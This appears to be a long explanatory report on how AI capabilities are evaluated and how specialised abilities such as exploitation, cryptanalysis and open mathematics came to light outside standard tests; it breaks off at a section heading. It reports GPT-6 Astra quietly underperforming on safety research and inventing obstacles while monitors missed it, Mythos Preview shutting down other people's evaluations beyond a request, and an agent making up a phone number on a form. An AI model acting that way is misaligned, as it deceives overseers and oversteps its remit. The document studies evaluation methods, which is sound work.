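Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models can learn to handle most combinations of skills. They treat each piece of text as requiring a random handful of skills, and assume that loss falls smoothly as models and their training data grow. Making both ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable part of the loss. A text that requires twice as many skills gives a model about twice as many chances to go wrong, so the larger model should handle combinations of eight skills roughly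 as well as the smaller one handled combinations of four. Because there are far more combinations than pieces of training text, most of the combinations the larger model can handle must be absent from that text.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with 101 language skills and 100 topics. A model might have to write two sentences about sewing that include a metaphor, a red herring and a particular form of logical argument. For each number of skills combined, the researchers drew 100 random combinations and gave the model three attempts at each. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows how often the model's best attempt earned full marks.

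| Skills to combine | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 53% | 28% |
| 3 | 68% | 20% | 2% |
| 4 | 52% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 36% | 4% | – |
| 6 | 29% | – | – |

Standard tests did not always predict these results. Qwen-14B beat LLaMA-2-70B on three popular benchmarks, one of them in programming, but earned full marks on 16% of pairs, against 28% for LLaMA-2-70B.

Yu and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 was only repeating its training text by removing the most common skills and marking more strictly. GPT-4 still succeeded on 12% of combinations of five skills and 8% of combinations of six. They estimated that training text of the size they assumed could contain at most 7% of the five-skill combinations and 0.1% of the six-skill ones. If so, more than a third of the successes with five skills, and almost all of those with six, were new combinations. The estimate assumes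 that skills appear in text independently, which the researchers could check only for pairs.

Later experiments show that models that learn separate skills cannot always combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on two mathematical skills separately often got more than 69% of the problems right on each, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem required both. By contrast, *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reports success on a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. After practice, models could handle more numbers and new ways of arranging the calculation, though some arrangements remained difficult.

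*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a partial explanation. Models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned, with practice, to solve problems with three to five parts. Models that had the same individual skills but had seen no combinations did not improve at all. A little experience of combining skills may help a model learn many other combinations. If so, an evaluator cannot safely infer from a test of separate skills whether a model can combine them.

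Skill-Mix shows that a hundred random combinations are enough to estimate a model's average success rate. Most combinations are of no practical interest, but their number becomes a problem when a particular one matters, such as knowledge of an obscure industrial controller together with skill at finding software flaws. Good results on each part would not show whether the model could do both at once, and a random test would almost never include the pair.

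### Abilities that were there already

Better elicitation can also bring out an ability without any change to the model itself. The published scores then stay the same until someone repeats the tests.

An early example is chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its reasoning before answering. According to Wei and colleagues, the technique beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters. An evaluator who had tried it on small models would have seen no reason to use it on large ones.

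More recently, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how letting models work for longer affected their performance on a set of narrow hacking tasks. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they could process at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took as many as 50 million. A test with a lower token limit would have recorded these tasks as failures. On public software engineering tests, raising the limit from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

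Extra computing does not help equally on all tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found only weak gains on HealthBench, a medical test. This may be because the answers depend on knowledge, which a model cannot always work out by thinking for longer. The automated grader may also have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or the set-up may have been a poor fit for the test.

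The effect of the scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work, also varies. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested different scaffolds on questions for general-purpose assistants. On the easiest questions, the choice of scaffold changed the scores of three Anthropic models, from weakest to strongest, by 25, 13 and 3 percentage points. On harder questions, it changed them by 26, 22 and 28 points, with the largest effect on the strongest model. Stronger models may therefore still need careful elicitation.

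*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much smaller effects when three open models attempted 642 programming tasks with three scaffolds. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. At success rates near 50%, even the small shares for scaffolds and models mean that scaffolds typically differ from the average by about 3 points and models by about 8. One model also scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one scaffold than with the other two. The difference between the two studies' results suggests that evaluators cannot use a single correction for poor elicitation across all kinds of work.

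AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) warns that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate AI agents, especially newer ones, and that some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. To reduce the cost, AISI has released a tool that stops testing once the estimate is precise or stable enough. Evaluators will need to use such tools carefully when looking for rare successes, because a task that a model solves only after 50 million tokens can look like a stable failure until then.

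## Have specialised abilities come to light outside the standard tests?

In 2026, developers discovered several specialised abilities by giving models open-ended work. The best-documented cases involve hacking, cryptography and mathematics, and another involves coding ability that a model had but did not fully use. The implications of each case for evaluators depend on whether a standard test existed, what its results were, who found the ability and whether they found it before release.

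### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026. The company gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, mainly because the model was so good at exploiting software flaws, a task that usually takes a specialist.

Standard hacking tests were close to saturation. Anthropic reports in Mythos Preview's system card, the safety report released with the model, that it solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges it attempted on each of ten tries. The company concluded that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the best models. On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos Preview scored 83%, up from 67% for the earlier Opus 4.6.

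Open-ended work on real software showed a much larger improvement. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave the model widely used programs and a short instruction to find a vulnerability. Over several weeks it found thousands of flaws that it rated as serious, and one of its discoveries had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Outside experts checked 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Unlike results on tests built from known flaws, these discoveries cannot be explained by memorisation, because nobody had reported the flaws before.

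The researchers also repeated an experiment in which models tried to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so Carlini and colleagues could describe very few of them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* provides independent evidence. It reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not tell whether the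 model could successfully attack a well-defended network.

Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, which focused on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the parts that involve ordinary computer networks, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. A long test can fail to measure a specialised ability when the model gets stuck on a more common task first.

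Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that no public test of exploitation was hard enough for Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced it. By late May, academic teams had produced two hard enough tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. The table shows how much the apparent gain in capability depends on the test.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
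|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |
| Average steps completed in AISI's 32-step attack | 16 | 22 |
| Firefox flaws turned into working attacks, several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Open-source programs fully taken over in Anthropic's internal test | 0 | 10 |
| Chrome flaws turned into complete attacks, out of 41 (ExploitBench) | 0 | 21 |
| Flaws exploited as intended, out of 898 (ExploitGym) | 15 | 157 |

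Mythos Preview succeeded on only about 17% of ExploitGym's tasks, but this was ten times as many as Opus 4.6. By August, OpenAI's Astra had already scored 100% on ExploitBench, another of the new tests.

At least one existing test showed the jump in ability. Anthropic regularly runs its models on open-source programs and grades the worst crash they can cause on a five-point scale. Opus 4.6 had never reached the top grade, so the scale had room to show a large improvement.

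Overall scores gave a less specific warning. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index showed the company's progress speeding up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3, depending on where its analysts divided the timeline. But most of the benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain, and a single number could not show that exploitation was the skill to worry about.

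Carlini and colleagues state that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills and attribute them to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for the hacking skills of its later model Opus 5. Outsiders cannot check this without the training records, and a model may learn such skills from security material that developers included for other reasons. But Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking when Moonshot removed such material, so Anthropic's explanation is plausible. If it is right, developers cannot choose which specialised abilities to test for based only on what they meant to teach.

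### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic reported another of Mythos Preview's specialised abilities only after the limited release. In April, the company had shown that the model could find programming mistakes in encryption software. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes how the model also found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. A small community of experts had previously done this work, called cryptanalysis.

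In about 60 hours, Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. It also sped up the best attack of its type on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher, by a factor of 200 to 800. Neither result threatened systems in use, and each cost about $100,000 in model usage.

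Anthropic could easily have missed the AES result. The model at first called the problem hopeless and stopped working on it. A researcher pointed out that models tend to assume such problems are impossible, and later sent a few short messages urging it to aim for original, publishable work. After several days, it found the main idea. An evaluator who stopped after the first runs would have recorded a failure.

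The result was also hard to check. The model found the attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, anyone can test a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running its code. For a theoretical speed-up, even a computer-checked proof may need experts to confirm that it proves the right statement.

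At about the same time, Anthropic's researchers and academic partners released *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 191 tasks built from real cryptographic schemes, most of them entrants in US government competitions to choose new standards. They describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of leading models on the basic building blocks of cryptography. Earlier tests mostly used toy ciphers, some of which experts broke in the 19th century, or weaknesses the test-makers had planted.

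Five models broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes for which practical attacks were already known. Among those with no known practical attack, they broke between 4% and 9% at full strength, a total of 14 different schemes across all five models. Ten had mistakes in their code, two had gaps in their specifications, and two had design flaws that, as far as Fluri and colleagues know, nobody had reported. The new discoveries would be easy to overlook in an average that low.

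The benchmark credits only attacks that a computer can carry out in practice, so the AES result would have counted as a failure. Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because the models' safeguards blocked the work. Such safeguards reduce misuse, but they can also prevent outside researchers from measuring an ability.

Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that US security agencies announced on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in the preceding months while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the US government's newer standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers.

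The companies therefore found this ability before release. They say they test cryptographic abilities at that stage, partly to give defenders time to act. But they are withholding their methods and exact timelines, and have not named a test. Outsiders cannot tell whether a fixed benchmark first revealed the ability or researchers discovered it through open-ended work, as they had with HAWK.

It is also unclear whether any published safety test had covered research-level cryptanalysis. CryptanalysisBench had been public since July, but developers may not have used it to decide whether a model was safe to release. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which came out after the July results, describes four tests of hacking ability, all of which concern software flaws and not cryptanalysis. Anthropic also wrote there that it had "yet to see novel offensive capability", a phrase from its definition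 of models that can carry out cyberattacks entirely on their own.

One system card shows that a model's published hacking tests can omit a specialised ability that the developer has already demonstrated in an earlier model. It does not establish what Anthropic tested on other models or what OpenAI tested.

### Progress on 372 problems out of 4,000

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They contained solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), adds that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Its success rate was therefore

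372 ÷ 4,000 = 9.3%.

A score of 9.3% would look poor on a benchmark, and the share of complete solutions must be even lower if some of the 372 were only partial progress. Yet some of OpenAI's results that month were historic. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes AI-generated algorithms that the company also published on 6 October, for multiplying whole numbers and for the Fourier transform, a basic tool for analysing signals. The multiplication algorithm needs very slightly fewer than about *n* log *n* steps for numbers with *n* digits. The mathematician David Harvey points out in a note on the algorithm that experts widely believed this was impossible. Later in October, OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus.

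A model can have a low average and still produce a historic result because problems differ so much in importance. If an evaluator had drawn 200 of the 4,000 problems at random to make a benchmark, the model would have solved or advanced about 19 of them, which gives a fairly good estimate of the average. But any particular problem would have had only a 5% chance of being included, so the evaluator would probably have missed the most important success.

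The score also needs a suitable comparison. A score of 9.3% may be far below what a student achieves on an examination with known answers, but the mathematicians who had tried the open problems on the list had not solved any. The score depends on the difficulty of the list too, because adding easier open problems would raise the percentage without any change in the model.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. But the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check, which makes it much easier to verify a large batch of specialised results.

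Mathematics benchmarks had provided only indirect evidence of whether models could solve open problems. Competitions such as AIME use problems with known answers, so even a perfect score does not show that a model can solve an open one. OMEGA's 2025 results gave some reason to doubt that models could combine mathematical skills, but those results came from particular models and exercises and were not a forecast of what the best models would achieve a year later.

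Individual results were a better guide. By July 2026, as Anthropic's report on cryptography notes, Google researchers had used Gemini to resolve several open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's researchers had used GPT to resolve the unit distance conjecture, and Claude Fable 5 had resolved the Jacobian conjecture. These successes showed that models could do original mathematics, but without the number of attempts, nobody could use them to predict how many of 4,000 problems a new model would solve. OpenAI found out how many by testing the model on the problems before release.

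### A hidden shortfall in GPT-6 Astra

Ordinary use can also reveal that a model is performing below its ability. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI reports that staff saw GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it was presented as research into making models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

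A coding benchmark that describes each task in only one way cannot reveal such a gap, because either figure could be mistaken for the model's true ability. Even with two versions of each task, evaluators need many items to detect the gap reliably. With 100 independent items in each version, a difference of six percentage points is only about 1.3 times its standard error. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 95% confidence level, evaluators would need about 490 items in each version, and more if several items belong to the same task.

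The public learned of the shortfall after the model's launch. At the start of September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. Astra launched that month, about two months before OpenAI published its findings. It is unclear when staff first noticed the problem.

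OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but did not find its exact cause. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. An evaluator who sees a refusal can try another approach, but unexplained poor work looks like inability.

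This matters for dangerous-capability evaluations because they are a form of safety research. If a model quietly reduces its effort on them, a low score cannot support the argument that it lacks a dangerous capability. OpenAI's comparison used coding tasks, so it does not show that Astra underperformed on tests of dangerous capabilities.

Anthropic had a comparable surprise with early versions of Mythos Preview, although it concerned the model's behaviour rather than its ability. Staff observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation, and it shut down similar evaluations that other people were running. Anthropic's automated audits had not shown how severe the problem was, because they did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well.

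### What the cases leave out

| Case | Standard test beforehand | Who found it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws (Mythos Preview) | Yes, but nearly saturated | Anthropic, mainly through work on real software | Before the limited release |
| Cryptanalysis (Mythos Preview) | Mostly toy ciphers and planted weaknesses | Anthropic, through open-ended research | Reported after the limited release |
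| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use (unreleased models) | CryptanalysisBench; the companies' own tests are undisclosed | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | Before release |
| Open mathematics problems (unreleased model) | Only for problems with known answers | OpenAI, by trying about 4,000 problems | Before release |
| Shortfall in safety research (GPT-6 Astra) | Coding tests that could not show the gap | OpenAI staff, during use | Published after release |

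These cases show that specialised abilities can be discovered outside standard tests, but not how often this happens. They are known because someone noticed something surprising and published it. When a routine benchmark detects a new ability, the result is usually reported only as a score in a system card, so the well-known cases probably under-represent the abilities that standard tests detect. They also exclude any abilities that nobody has found.

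In most of the cases, the developer found the ability before general release. This timing is also less reassuring than it looks, because developers have the best access to a model at that stage and good reason to publicise a danger they caught in time. A criminal who discovers an ability after release has strong reason to keep quiet about it.

Commercial interests may distort the picture further. Axios notes that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to convince investors that their businesses were growing quickly. Even an alarming ability can impress investors. Independent checks, such as AISI's tests and computer-checked proofs, are therefore stronger evidence than a developer's description of its own model.

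Early impressions can also overstate a model's abilities. In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic's staff credited Mythos Preview with several major independent research contributions. When the company investigated, it found that each contribution was real but either smaller than it had seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that investigating only positive claims introduced some selection bias.

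Published failures help to balance such stories, which could easily lead readers to assume that a model with one remarkable skill has all the related ones. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could escape from some restricted computer environments through known weaknesses, but it found no new way out of one that was up to date and properly configured.

The known abilities were also easier to find because success is often easy to recognise. An attack either takes control of a program or does not, and a computer can check a formal proof. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its launch announcement for a later model, that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during pre-release testing.

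People without a large research team can also discover specialised abilities. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) describes giving the model a 370-year-old coded message that people had tried and failed to read. The model reached a solution in 44 minutes without further help, using clues in the book where the message appeared. If a solution produces a readable message, that is good evidence that it is right.

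There are few such quick checks in biology, because a plan that looks convincing may fail in the laboratory. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed their task within 16 hours without the model. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model did not cross Anthropic's next threshold for biological risk, but doubts that these methods would catch a sudden improvement in advance. No biological case has been as striking as those in hacking and mathematics, which may be because models have no comparable ability in biology, or only because such an ability would be harder to notice.

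Two independent searches of the same model could give a rough estimate of how many abilities remain undiscovered. Suppose one team finds 20 abilities, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's discoveries, so it may have found about a quarter of all the abilities, which would put the total at 15 ÷ ¼ = 60. The teams found 30 different abilities between them, so about 30 would remain undiscovered.

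This method, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations, assumes that the teams search independently and that every ability is equally easy to find. Teams with similar training tend to look in the same places, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries separately, but they have not disclosed how many weaknesses each found or how many both found.

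## How can evaluators find abilities they did not think to test?

Two teams that search in the same places will miss the same abilities, so evaluators need methods for finding ones they would not think of themselves. The oldest of these methods comes from personnel testing, where psychologists have long had to write exams about jobs they have never done.

### Asking the people who do the work

Psychologists start with a job analysis, a systematic study of a job's tasks and the abilities they require. Licensing bodies use this analysis to decide what their exams should cover. According to *Overview and current management of computerized adaptive testing in licensing/certification examinations*, practitioners, supervisors and educators supply information about the work, and a representative committee turns it into an exam plan. The organisation must repeat the study at least every five years.

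Much of the information comes from surveys in which practitioners rate each task for frequency and importance. Exam-makers combine the ratings in different ways. In *Leadership tasks in public health*, practitioners rated 103 tasks from 1 ("never") to 6 ("daily") for frequency and from 1 to 5 for criticality, and the researchers averaged the two. *Practice analysis of junior doctors in Ethiopia* added them instead. *The pearls and pitfalls of setting high-quality multiple choice questions* recommends multiplying a condition's frequency by its effect on health, then dividing the exam's questions between topics in proportion to the results. For a health coach exam, *Advancing a new evidence-based professional in health care* describes a threshold based on importance alone, typically an average rating of at least 2.0 (lenient) or 3.0 (strict).

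A local health department might investigate a suspected botulism outbreak only once in five years, but the stakes are high. Practitioners might rate that task 2 for frequency and 5 for importance, and rate writing a weekly report on case numbers 5 for frequency and 2 for importance.

| | Botulism outbreak | Weekly report |
|---|---|---|
| Times done in five years | 1 | 260 |
| Average of the two ratings | 3.5 | 3.5 |
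| Product of the two ratings | 10 | 10 |
| Importance of at least 3.0 | Keep | Drop |

A random sample of the department's work would almost never include the outbreak. The averaging and multiplying rules give the outbreak as many questions as the report, and the strict importance rule keeps the outbreak but drops the report. Licensing bodies use these ratings to choose questions, whereas GDPval averaged similar ratings only to choose occupations.

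Surveys can still underrate a specialised task because few respondents have done it. Suppose 200 people answer, and only ten have ever investigated such an outbreak. If those ten rate its importance to their job as 5 and the other 190 rate it as 1, the average is 1.2, which is too low even for the lenient standard. One solution is to have someone other than the respondents judge the stakes. In *Are we under-utilizing the talents of primary care personnel?*, staff reported which tasks they did and how often, while trained analysts rated how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. Another solution is to reserve part of the exam for a topic. The health coaches' exam-makers set aside 5% of their exam for legal and ethical matters after about 95% of respondents agreed that it should cover them.

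Ratings can rank only the tasks already on the list. To find others, psychologists collect critical incidents. John C. Flanagan developed this technique after running a wartime programme to select American combat pilots. Interviewers ask people to describe a specific event in which someone's actions made a crucial difference, for better or worse, then establish the facts and work out what decided the outcome. The American Board of Emergency Medicine did something similar for its new exam. *Validity Evidence for the New American Board of Emergency Medicine Certifying Examination* reports that the board asked employers why they dismissed doctors. A common reason was poor communication, which a list of medical procedures would probably have missed.

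An investigator of a botulism outbreak might recall that doctors first diagnosed two patients with strokes, and that nobody connected the cases until a nurse noticed that both patients had eaten at the same church supper. Evaluators could turn this story into a test by giving a model a month of hospital notes in which the word "botulism" never appears and checking whether it connects the two cases. This would avoid a weakness of many benchmarks of economic work, which give the model the clue that an expert would have had to find.

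Job analysis covers only work that people already do and will talk about. Evaluators cannot interview people about carrying out a form of cyberattack that does not exist yet, and fraudsters are unlikely to answer a survey. Some AI abilities may have no human counterpart, such as searching thousands of programs in a day for one kind of flaw. AI also changes a great deal in the five years between studies. The method relies heavily on judgement too. *Review of methods to identify the critical job-tasks*, which covers the emergency services, notes that there are no published guidelines and no single correct procedure. Benchmark developers rarely have to defend their choices to anyone, unlike employers and licensing bodies, which expect to defend theirs in court.

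### Exams written by models

Language models can write tests for far more occupations than a team of experts could. In *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings Institution working paper, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) started with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from business and finance, computing and management. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet list the tools and materials that an exam on each task would need. They kept only the 149 tasks (7.2%) that could be tested remotely using text and data, without tools.

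For each of these tasks, a model wrote an overview for the examiner, instructions for the candidate, fictional materials such as a company's accounts, rules for submitting answers, an answer key and a program to grade submissions. The program then graded the answer key. If the key scored below 99%, the model rewrote the key and the program, and after three failures the researchers discarded the exam. Claude produced valid exams for 123 of the 149 tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 116 and OpenAI's o3 for 24. The researchers had developed the procedure with Claude, which probably gave Claude an advantage.

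Some of the tasks come from occupations that a selection by total pay would rarely include, such as funeral service managers and managers of biomass power plants. But the filter tends to select the office work in these jobs. The biomass task in the published results, for example, is to prepare the plant's budget.

Thirteen models took the exams, and the best had median scores just under 80%. The average score rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those from 2025, partly because the newer models followed instructions better. About half of GPT-4o's submissions were invalid, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it.

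The scores also depended heavily on which model wrote the exam. On the 13 tasks for which all three models produced valid exams, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 26% on o3's exams, 54% on its own and 72% on Gemini's. No human professionals took the exams for comparison, so nobody can tell which figure is closest to its ability at the real work. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that when models test models, the scores could stop reflecting real performance.

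In an MIT study of thousands of ordinary tasks, Mertens and colleagues had GPT-5 write six examples for each of more than 11,500 tasks, but relied on workers to check the examples and grade the answers. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, and between September 2025 and July 2026 they got usable ratings for only 58% of the tasks. Participants chose tasks from their own occupations, so the missing tasks probably come disproportionately from occupations with few members on the survey platform. The study also required only six months' experience, which is far too little for judging many kinds of expert work.

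### Grading without experts

An AI judge would remove the wait, but judges that rank answers sensibly can still differ widely on how many are good enough. Suppose a paralegal scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 out of 9, where 7 means usable without edits. An AI judge that scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 ranks them in the same order, but rates none of them usable, while the paralegal rates three usable.

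*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) compared AI judges with workers, using 4,501 ratings from the MIT project. Workers found 61.1% of the answers acceptable. Across 33 combinations of AI judge, prompt and training, the figure ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%. Most of the judges were harsher than the workers. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted most of the answers in only 0.3% of occupations, whereas workers did so in 68.7%. The judges were not especially good at ranking answers either. The best judge put 65.8% of pairs in the same order as the workers, compared with 64.3% for a simple statistical model based only on which words an answer contained.

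Each answer had only one human rating, so some of the disagreement may come from the workers. The researchers could correct a judge's average by comparing its scores with workers' ratings, but this needs ratings from people who know the work, which evaluators lack for a rare speciality. Even after correction, the best judge's scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. Clearer criteria may help, since Li and colleagues found while building JobBench that ambiguity was the main reason AI judges disagreed about the same answer. But removing that ambiguity also takes someone who knows what a good answer looks like.

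### Models that look for abilities

In all these methods, someone still supplies a list of work. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, removed the list. One model, the "scientist", invents tasks for another, the "subject", in a loop:

1. The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and proposes something new, with two examples and a way of grading them.
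2. It checks its proposal for mistakes, sees how the subject does and adjusts the difficulty.
3. GPT-4o compares the proposal with the five most similar earlier tasks and rejects it if it is not "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task five times and passes if it succeeds at least 60% of the time.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks for about $450, or 34 cents each. Members of the public judged 92% of the tasks to be clear and valid. The search found some odd failures. For example, when asked to start with 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, GPT-4o answered 10 instead of 12. About a fifth of the proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds, so the search had not run out of new tasks.

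But its ideas leaned strongly towards the familiar. The researchers sorted the tasks into 25 groups. Those devoted mainly to puzzles, games, music, stories, humour, poetry, wordplay and recipes contain 648 tasks, almost half the total. Legal work accounts for 41, and GPT-4o passed them all, which suggests that they were easy or the grading was lenient. One success that the researchers selected as surprising was on a "variant" of Einstein's riddle, about five neighbours and their pets. Its clues and answers are those of a famous puzzle from the 1960s, so GPT-4o may have remembered the solution.

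With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the scientist, the search produced 2,873 tasks of a very different kind. About 22% fall into groups with "quantum" in the name, such as quantum-inspired music. These tasks are unusual, but few people need them done. The groups also include 28 tasks on quantum and post-quantum cryptography, and GPT-4o passed 75% of them. Someone auditing coverage would count this speciality as tested, but the result is almost no evidence of whether a model could break a real cipher, as Claude Mythos Preview later did with HAWK.

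Lu and colleagues suggest using several models as scientists to widen the search. This should help, but perhaps less than it appears. *Enhancing Diversity of LLM-Generated Educational Tasks* (2025) cites evidence that each model repeats itself and that different models produce similar outputs. According to *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), a model that generates material in separate batches keeps returning to its most probable ideas because it does not remember earlier batches. The archive of past tasks in automated discovery partly makes up for this missing memory. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which concerns artificial conversations for training, adds that ordinary generation is least likely to produce rare, difficult and safety-relevant cases. Listing such cases by hand does not solve the problem, because the list contains only what its author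 anticipated.

Automated grading is also least reliable on the hardest tasks, which matter most in a search for expert abilities. GPT-4o's verdicts mostly agreed with people's, but agreement fell on tasks that people rated "very difficult". As tasks got harder, people judged the model successful much less often, while the automated pass rate hardly changed. Members of the public picked 37% of the results as surprising, so the researchers selected the interesting ones themselves.

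A successor, ACE, reduces testing by predicting some of the results. In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) used OpenAI's o4-mini to divide mathematics into 78 abilities and write 8,529 problems. ACE places similar abilities close together on a map, tests a few, predicts the scores of the others, and then tests the ability whose predicted score is least certain. The method assumes that similar abilities have similar scores, so it should work well if, for example, a model that can solve linear equations can also factor expressions. But if a model is exceptional at one skill and mediocre at similar ones, ACE could confidently predict mediocre scores for all of them and might never test the exceptional one.

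### One long task, studied closely

Evaluators can also give a system a real job and watch everything it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. It typically involves one task or a handful, each of which would take a person days or weeks, often with real websites and customers. People may help the system past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a check that the user is human. The main result is a detailed study of the system's records rather than a score.

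For their first trial, they asked an AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the bureaucracy, which included security certificates, a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to step in five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent lost track of where it had stored its login details.

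The records contained several things nobody had set out to test. Apple's form required a phone number, and the agent made one up. While waiting for the review, it found a cheaper way to check for news and cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour without being asked. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing, which Apple's reviewers had evidently missed or ignored. A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple published the app would not have revealed any of these.

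The trial cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on building and submitting the app. Setting up the trial also took two rehearsals and about eight hours of a person's time. Other trials have cost far more. For example, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer.

At such prices, evaluators usually run a task once. One success in one attempt is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 5%. But it proves that the task is possible, which is often what matters for an early warning. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them so that the company could prepare for a flood of automated submissions. As in any other test, a failure is harder to interpret. Human help that keeps the trial going can also make the system look more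 independent than it is unless evaluators record every intervention.

Open-world evaluations reveal unexpected behaviour within a task, but someone still has to choose the task. Watching an agent publish an app, for example, would not reveal a talent for cryptanalysis. Judging the result also takes expertise. Enthusiasts saw Anthropic's compiler as months of expert engineering done in days, while critics stressed how far it fell short of what a competent compiler engineer would produce.

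### Letting specialists choose

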